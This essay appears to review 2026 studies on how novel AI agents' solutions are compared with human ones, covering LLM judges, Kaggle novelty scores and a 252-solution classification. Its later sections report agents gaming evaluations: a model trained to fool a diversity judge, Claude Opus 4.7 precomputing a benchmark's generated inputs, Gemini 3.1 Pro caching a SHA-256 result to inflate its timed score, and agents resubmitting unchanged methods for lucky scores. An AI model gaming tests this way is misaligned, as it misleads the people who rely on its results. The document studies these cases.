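People also have trouble keeping to one level of abstraction. For 20 competition problems, the same researchers collected human solutions, merged by hand those that shared a core plan, and checked how many of the resulting methods a model found in 32 attempts. One problem asks for the number of ways to color the 12 line segments of a two-by-two grid red or blue so that every small square has two red sides. Of the four human methods the researchers list, three sort the colorings by how many of the four inner segments are red and add up the same cases, 1 + 16 + 48 + 16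 + 1 = 82. These three differ mainly in whether they describe the cases with equations, patterns of segments or paths.

The original model found one of the four methods and the trained model found three, a reported rise in coverage from 25% to 75%. But the trained model's three methods all add up the same cases. If these three count as one method, each model found one method out of two, and the improvement disappears. Training increased coverage on only four problems, including this one.

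### How closely two judges agree

Two judges following the same instructions can still group solutions differently. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 123 competition problems. GPT-6-Luna summarized the strategy of each solution in a sentence or two, and GPT-6.1-Sol sorted the summaries for each problem into groups. Claude Opus 5.5 then sorted the same summaries. The average adjusted Rand index between the two sets of groups was 0.72.

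The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of grouping the same items. It asks, for every pair of items, whether each judge put the two together. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that one judge puts together, $B$ the number that the other judge puts together, $T$ the number that both put together, and $N$ the number of all possible pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-AB/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)-AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the number of pairs that both judges would group together by chance, given the sizes of their groups. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and averages 0 when the judges agree no more than by chance.

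Suppose one judge sorts six solutions into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. The first judge puts six pairs together and the second puts four together, all of which are among the first judge's six. There are 15 possible pairs, so chance would give 6 × 4/15 = 1.6 shared pairs. The average of the two judges' pair counts is 5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 1.6)/(5 − 1.6), or 0.71.

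Two judges who disagree only about whether solution 6 is its own approach can therefore produce an index close to Yeo and colleagues' average. For many purposes that is good agreement. But if solution 6 came from an agent and the other five came from people, one judge would put the agent's novelty rate at 0% and the other would put it at 100%.

The 0.72 also covers only the second half of the procedure. Both judges worked from GPT-6-Luna's summaries, so they could not disagree about details the summaries left out. As with Gao and colleagues' labels for agents' behavior, agreement between models does not show that the models would agree with people.

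### What happens when a model is trained against the judge

Lee and colleagues used their judge to test whether training narrows the range of approaches a model uses. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The smaller model's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8%, but the average number of approaches among 16 of its correct solutions to a problem fell from 2.302 to 1.786. The larger model's average fell from 1.956 to 1.761.

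They also tried methods that add a reward for variety. The table shows how many approaches two judges found in the smaller model's solutions.

| Training | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.129 |
| Correct answers only | 1.786 | 1.791 |
| Plus varied embeddings | 1.853 | 1.766 |
| Plus varied wording | 1.519 | 1.756 |
| Plus varied equations | 1.884 | 1.712 |

Both judges found fewer approaches after every kind of training, so that result looks reliable. The ranking of the methods looks less reliable, because rewarding varied equations preserved the most approaches according to GPT-5.2 and the fewest according to Claude Sonnet 5. The results for the different methods also overlapped when the researchers repeated the training three times. A judge can be reliable enough to detect a large drop in variety but too unreliable to rank methods that are close together.

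The reward for varied wording made the wording more varied later in training, but 80.6% of that gain came from greater differences in wording between solutions with the same approach.

One remedy is to reward what the judge measures. During training, Lee and colleagues had a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, group each problem's correct solutions by approach. In one version, each correct solution in a group of $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus was 1 for a solution with a unique approach and 0.5 for each of four similar solutions. They kept GPT-5.2 out of the training and used it as an independent check.

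The number of approaches fell by 18% by the Qwen judge's count, from 2.031 to 1.657, and by 38% by GPT-5.2's count, from 2.302 to 1.426. GPT-5.2's final count was lower than its count after training on correct answers alone. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training but fewer afterwards, and the same reversal occurred with two other versions of the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge counted as different when they were not.

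The model did not gain much from the exploitation. In the version with $1/\sqrt{n}$, even the Qwen judge counted slightly fewer approaches than the 1.702 it had counted after ordinary training. The experiment also used only one small model. Still, the gap between the judges is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions doesn't carry over to solutions from a model trained to score well with that judge.

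Simpler measures are easier to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for four-word sequences that appeared in none of its other solutions, the model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's labels and rewarded solutions that it classified as different from the others. A model with four billion parameters then solved 26.9% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training, and 61.0% within 128 attempts, compared with 53.4%. These results don't contradict the finding about judges, because they measure accuracy and not the number of approaches. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the judge's bonus raised accuracy on single attempts from 27.8% to 29.7% even though the number of approaches fell. Li and colleagues' classifier agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 test pairs,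 but Llama's labels follow their low threshold for a difference.

### From short solutions to long trajectories

The distinctions in these studies are still useful, because knowing that two solutions follow different plans helps predict whether they will fail together. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct plans for solving each problem and had it make 16 attempts. The most common answer was right 58.1% of the time when all 16 attempts followed one plan, and 64.9% of the time when they were divided among four.

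A judge with 85% accuracy can be poor at detecting novelty. Suppose an agent finds an approach that none of ten people used, and a judge compares the agent's solution with each person's. If the judge wrongly matches 15% of the pairs that differ, and its errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that it matches the agent's solution to at least one person's, so the new approach counts as familiar. At GPT-5.2's error rate on undisputed pairs, 2 in 64, the chance is still 27%.

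A judge's errors are probably not independent, since it is likely to make the same mistake about similar solutions. The calculation still shows a drawback of enlarging the reference set. Adding people makes the set more likely to include a familiar approach, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a false match. Telling the judge to merge doubtful cases increases that risk.

Long trajectories raise problems that did not come up in these tests. All 80 of Lee and colleagues' pairs consisted of short, correct solutions written by models. An agent working for an hour may try one approach, abandon it and finish with another. When a solution changed approach, Yeo and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna to describe only the final one, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem but would discard much of a long trajectory. If the analyst instead labels each stretch of work separately, someone has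 to decide where the stretches begin and end, and these decisions caused most of the method-level errors in MAP.

Correctness is also harder to establish in office work. Two of the six solutions to the triangle problem put the right angle at the wrong corner, but this did no harm because neither used it afterwards. In office work, an error or fabrication partway through can be the most important difference between two trajectories, and a judge looking only for the main idea would ignore it. Office tasks also have fewer methods with agreed names than algebra does, and people agreed much less often on geometry than on algebra. Even a judge of programs written for Kaggle competitions must be tested separately against human labels.

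Models wrote both solutions in every pair, which is the most serious gap for comparisons between agents and people. A judge that separates solutions because of differences in style would make few errors on such pairs but many more when a person wrote one of the solutions. Researchers could test for this by collecting trajectories in which people and agents followed the same assigned approach, and mixing them with trajectories that followed different ones. Two people would label each pair independently, and the researchers would report the judge's errors separately for human pairs, agent pairs and mixed pairs. If the judge wrongly separated mixed pairs more often than human pairs, part of an agent's apparent originality would come from how its work is recorded and written.

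## Whether agents' solutions depart from human ones

Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about how original agents are, but both findings could be true because the studies measured novelty in very different ways. Bhushan and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5 departed further from existing human solutions than gold medallists did in the same machine-learning competitions. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 252 solutions by agents on newer models and found a new approach in only three.

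### Kaggle solutions against public notebooks

Many competitors on Kaggle publish their programs as notebooks. Bhushan and colleagues ran agents using GPT-5 or a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on ten past competitions, including one about recognizing diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. They divided each run into episodes, each covering one plan from the agent's proposal to a working program with a valid score. A plan that needs five rounds of debugging is therefore still one episode. A run could last eight hours and contain up to ten episodes.

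To score an episode, a small model summarizes the agent's program in at most 200 words. It summarizes people's notebooks under the same instructions, which removes differences in coding style. An embedding search then finds the human solutions with the closest summaries, and GPT-5 compares the agent's solution with them in six respects: how it breaks down the problem, its core algorithm, how it represents the data, how it trains, how the program is organized, and what knowledge of the task it uses. The agent counts as departing in one of these respects only if it differs in that respect from every one of the retrieved solutions.

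| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | A variant of a human solution |
| 1 | A human strategy with a smaller change that no neighbor makes |
| 2 | Different from every neighbor in one major respect, such as the algorithm |
| 3 | Different in two or three major respects |
| 4 | Different in at least four respects, including the algorithm and the breakdown of the problem |

The human solutions for comparison were notebooks that reached medal standard but that people submitted after the competition had closed.

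| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bronze-medal notebooks | 0.293 |
| Silver-medal notebooks | 0.524 |
| Gold-medal notebooks | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent frameworks | 0.800 and 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.423 |
| Agents' solutions to a different task | 2.39 |

GPT-5 scored higher than the gold medallists on nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, predicting ventilator pressure, the medallists averaged 1.857 and GPT-5 averaged 0.968. Qwen3-32B did not differ reliably from the gold medallists, so the paper's general claim that language-model agents are more novel than medallists holds only for GPT-5.

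Even GPT-5's average is modest on this scale. A solution that scores 1 still has a recognizably human core idea, and the average would be 1.42 if 58% of GPT-5's solutions scored 1 and 42% scored 2.

The last row of the table comes from a check on whether GPT-5's solutions were merely odd. Bhushan and colleagues took programs that agents had written for one kind of data, such as images, and scored them against human notebooks for another kind, such as text. These mismatched programs averaged 2.39. GPT-5's solutions to the right task averaged only 1.42, and the researchers conclude that their novelty was relevant to the task. This doesn't follow, because a mixture of 59% gold-medal notebooks and 41% programs for the wrong task would have the same average. The check does show that a solution can score high on novelty by being useless. In one run on the cassava leaf task, the agent reached a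 novelty score of 4 in its fourth episode, then spent six more episodes refining the idea without improving accuracy. Only 21.25% of GPT-5's runs reached medal standard.

In the study's human validation, three annotators rated 300 episodes by how much each departed from the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run, and GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.732. The comparison with human notebooks uses a different scale. Switching from one type of neural network to another, for example, can earn a 4 for novelty within a run but only a 2 for novelty relative to people if nothing else differs. Bhushan and colleagues report no human ratings on the second scale, so it is unclear whether people would also rank GPT-5 above the medallists.

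The medallists and GPT-5 also worked and were scored under different conditions. The judge compared GPT-5's solutions with all the notebooks for a competition, but compared each medallist's solutions only with earlier notebooks. A larger reference set makes it harder for a solution to look new, so this difference cannot explain GPT-5's lead.

Other differences between the two groups could explain the gap between their averages. The medallists could read the published notebooks, and someone who reworks a winning solution will score close to zero, so their average doesn't show how much people differ when they work independently. The medallists were also selected for success, while GPT-5's average covers weak solutions as well as strong ones. It would be fairer to compare them with the GPT-5 solutions that reached medal standard.

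The judge also saw the agent's own written plan, whereas a medallist's "plan" was the small model's summary of the notebook. An agent that described an ordinary method in unusual terms, or at greater length, might gain from this. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) illustrates how length can affect a novelty score. The study asked ten language models and 100 people to describe a creature from another planet, and counted in how many of ten respects it differed from animals on Earth. Every model averaged higher than the people, but any feature that a description left out counted as Earth-like, so longer descriptions had more chances to score. The Kaggle study's 200-word limit on summaries is a sensible precaution against this, but it does not apply to the agents' plans.

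### 252 solutions in eight categories

Li and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks. In each task, the agent started with a working but deliberately poor program and had between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involved making software faster, seven involved developing machine-learning models, and the rest were puzzles or programs for graphics processors. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the best-scoring attempt, which gave 252 solutions.

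Claude Opus 4.8 then read the program changes, the revision history and the agent's journal, and assigned each solution to one of eight categories.

| Category | What the solution does |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changes only numbers, such as the learning rate |
| Training signal or data | Changes what a model learns from or how it is rewarded |
| Structural swap | Replaces the poor starting method with a textbook one |
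| Stacking | Combines two or more known improvements |
| Search and hard-code | Searches for an answer and writes it into the program |
| Exploiting the evaluation | Takes advantage of the test instead of doing the task |
| Novel approach | Uses a core idea clearly outside the standard methods for the task |
| Other | Is incomplete, crashed or fits nowhere else |

Stacking was the most common category for every model and accounted for 111 solutions (44.0%). Another 16 (6.3%) exploited the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. Three solutions (1.2%) were novel.

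The judge could label a solution novel only if a competent practitioner would not recognize its core idea as a known technique. An idea borrowed from another field or a new way of framing the problem could qualify, but not an elegant version of a textbook method or a combination of twelve known improvements. When in doubt, the judge had to choose another category.

Li and colleagues then reviewed every candidate for the novel category by hand. They could remove solutions from the category this way but could not find novel ones that the judge had placed elsewhere, so the true number of novel solutions may be higher than three.

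All three novel solutions combine familiar parts. GLM-5.2 joined two known constructions into a circuit that compares numbers without spare bits. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and shifting the picture accordingly. LongCat-2.0 found an unusual way to disable an image classifier.

The study has no human baseline, so the 1.2% is hard to interpret. If only one expert solution in a hundred would also count as novel, the agents are about as original as experts. The researchers could start by classifying the 36 expert-written reference solutions, one for each task. But if experts' solutions were novel at the same rate as the agents', there would be a 65% chance of finding no novel ones among the 36, so this check could reveal only a much higher human rate.

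### What could explain the gap

| | Bhushan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every episode with a valid score | The best of three attempts |
| Description | Short summary and the agent's plan | Code changes, revision history and journal |
| Reference set | Nearest notebooks from the same competition | Standard methods for the task, as the judge knows them |
| Threshold | A scale on which small changes count | Yes or no, and the core idea must be new |
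| Human comparison | Medallists | None |

The different thresholds could explain much of the gap. A program with an unusual data-preparation step scores 1 in the Kaggle study and raises GPT-5's average, but it would not count as novel among the 252. With an average of 1.42, at most 36% of GPT-5's solutions can have scored 4, and the share could be close to zero.

The reference sets shift the results in the same direction. Bhushan and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses hand-designed features with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. If even one of the neighbors did the same, the agent scores 0, even though most people used neural networks. If none of them did, the same program would probably score 3, because both its algorithm and its representation of the data would differ from theirs. The rule in *Beyond Final Scores* would classify it as a textbook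 method in either case.

The choice of unit may matter less than it seems. Keeping only the best of three attempts would remove many novel solutions if unusual ideas usually performed badly. Bhushan and colleagues found 92 episodes in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. Their main experiments could have produced up to 2,400 episodes, and about 4% of them, or up to 96, would fall into both groups if novelty and performance were unrelated. This gives little sign that GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B's most novel solutions were especially bad, although the other study's models and tasks could differ.

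The tasks might explain part of the gap, since speeding up a well-studied algorithm probably leaves less room for new ideas than an open competition. The age of the models could explain it only if newer models were less original than GPT-5, released in 2025. That is possible, because training on correct answers can reduce the number of approaches a model uses, but neither study tests this.

These explanations can't be separated until some solutions have been scored both ways. The most useful next step would be to sort GPT-5's Kaggle solutions and the medallists' notebooks into the eight categories. If very few of GPT-5's solutions turned out to be novel, the gap would come mainly from how the two studies score solutions. If many did, differences in the tasks or the models would explain more of it. Rescoring the 252 solutions by the Kaggle method would be harder, because those tasks have one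 expert solution each instead of hundreds of notebooks.

One rescoring still wouldn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the reference set. To do so, researchers could keep the Kaggle notebooks as the reference set and ask the judge only whether the core idea appears in any of them.

### One attack on an image classifier

The verdict on LongCat-2.0's solution can change with the level of abstraction. The task was to push an image classifier's accuracy below 12% by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored numbers. The standard method is to calculate which bits affect the classifier's errors most, search for a small set that does enough damage, and write that set into the program. GPT-5.5 did this in one attempt, which Li and colleagues classify as search and hard-code. LongCat-2.0 instead identified a few bits in the layers that rescale signals inside the network, where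 a small change severely disrupts everything that follows.

At the most detailed level, each solution is a set of bits to flip, and LongCat's would count as new if nobody had chosen exactly that set before. One level up, it is not new, because it and the standard method both flip bits in stored numbers. At the level of the approach, it is new again, because it relies on an insight about the network's structure, while the standard method relies on a search. At the level of the goal, it is not new, because both ruin the classifier.

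The judge's instructions may also have influenced its verdict on the approach. Li and colleagues deliberately gave the judge no worked example of a novel solution, so that it would not look for one particular kind of idea. But their list of signs of novelty includes asking which single stored number would break the whole network if set to zero, which is very close to what LongCat did. The researchers confirmed the label by hand, so it may well be right, but the judge had no such hint for most of the other tasks and could have missed equally good ideas there.

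Whether Kimi-K2.7-Code's video solution departs from human ones depends on which human solutions it is compared with. Its idea may be new for this task, but video compression has long worked the same way, by shifting parts of the previous frame and storing a correction for the errors that remain.

### Ideas for alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with people who had worked on the same problems. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of other language models. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours for each idea. A language model scored the novelty of ideas for two of the faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking.

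| Source of the idea | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method when they had to pass a novelty check | 64 | 66 |

Without the novelty check, the agents' winning methods scored almost the same for novelty as the people's ideas. With the check, the scores rose, but the agents could pursue a method only if a judge found it novel enough. Much of the increase therefore comes from selecting methods for the same quality the researchers then measured. A second judge that had no part in the selection would give better evidence, since Lee and colleagues found that a model can learn to satisfy one judge without becoming more varied as measured by another.

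In simulated conversations designed to provoke each fault, the more novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. There was only one such run for each fault, so these differences could be due to chance.

At a higher level of abstraction, an encoding that recorded only the kind of training would show almost no variety among the agents' methods for either sycophancy or power seeking. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

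People and agents could also arrive at the same idea. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both involved finding out what the model answers when nobody is pressing it to lie, then training it to give the same answer under pressure. They differed mainly in refinements. The human proposal cites published work that had already tried this mechanism on the same small model, and the agents began with a survey of the literature. The ideas may therefore match because both had read similar papers, rather than because they think alike.

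### A new theorem built on earlier work

A proof can establish a new result using mostly familiar methods. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced AI-generated results, including a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but for decades nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI asked outside experts to organize the review of the work.

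*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the expert committee's statement of November 25, explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to determine whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction rests on.

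The proof is therefore new at the level of the result, but at least part of its approach is inherited. Douglas and colleagues do not say which steps are new, so we can't tell from their statement how much of the method came from the AI. If every step turned out to have a precedent, the rule used for the 252 solutions could classify the proof as stacking, even though mathematicians had been unable to prove the result for decades. Solutions can thus contain few novel techniques and still produce important new results.

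Finding the precedents can take a long time. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) assesses 38 groups of results from OpenAI's October release and reports patterns including established methods applied in new settings and rediscoveries that do not cite the original. It calls something new only relative to the literature examined so far. A rediscovery looks original until someone finds the earlier paper, just as an agent's Kaggle solution looks original if the search misses the notebook that resembles it.

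### Familiar techniques that cheat

An agent can cheat using ordinary techniques, so a lack of novelty should not reassure someone concerned with risk. One of the 36 tasks was to compute the edit distance between a million pairs of strings as fast as possible. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how the test generated its supposedly random pairs. Its program recreated the pairs and calculated all the answers before the clock started, then looked them up during the timed test. It received full marks. Calculating answers in advance and storing them in a table is standard programming, but this program would be useless for any other strings.

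Storing results for later use, or caching, appears in several of the solutions that Li and colleagues describe, with very different consequences:

- To speed up a text search, Claude Opus 4.7 stacked about twelve known improvements, including several caches. This was legitimate and useful.
- In another experiment, the same model spent six rounds adding caches to the edit-distance program. They only slowed it down, because most of the pairs were different.
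- Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It stored the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620 although the function was no faster. It had picked up the trick on an earlier task and written it down as a lesson for later ones.

An encoding that recorded only the technique would label all three "caching". Only the third matters for safety, and it differs from the others in that the program no longer performs its task.

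Chen and colleagues found a kind of cheating that involved no new method. Their monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation in the scoring might give it a better result.

Li and colleagues conclude that when agents depart from standard techniques, they are more likely to exploit the evaluation than to find a validated new approach. They counted 16 exploits and 3 validated new approaches, but two features of the study affect this comparison. Picking the best-scoring attempt favors exploits, because they often score very well. If an exploit always beat honest attempts and was equally likely in every run, the 6.3% of best attempts that were exploits would correspond to about 2.2% of all runs. Also, under the study's instructions, an exploit can never count as novel, so readers can't tell from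 the categories whether any of the 16 used a new technique.

Researchers would learn more by recording separately whether the technique is new and whether the solution still works outside the test. The second is often much easier to check. For the edit-distance task, they could run the program on newly generated pairs and see whether its answers are still correct, without judging its novelty.
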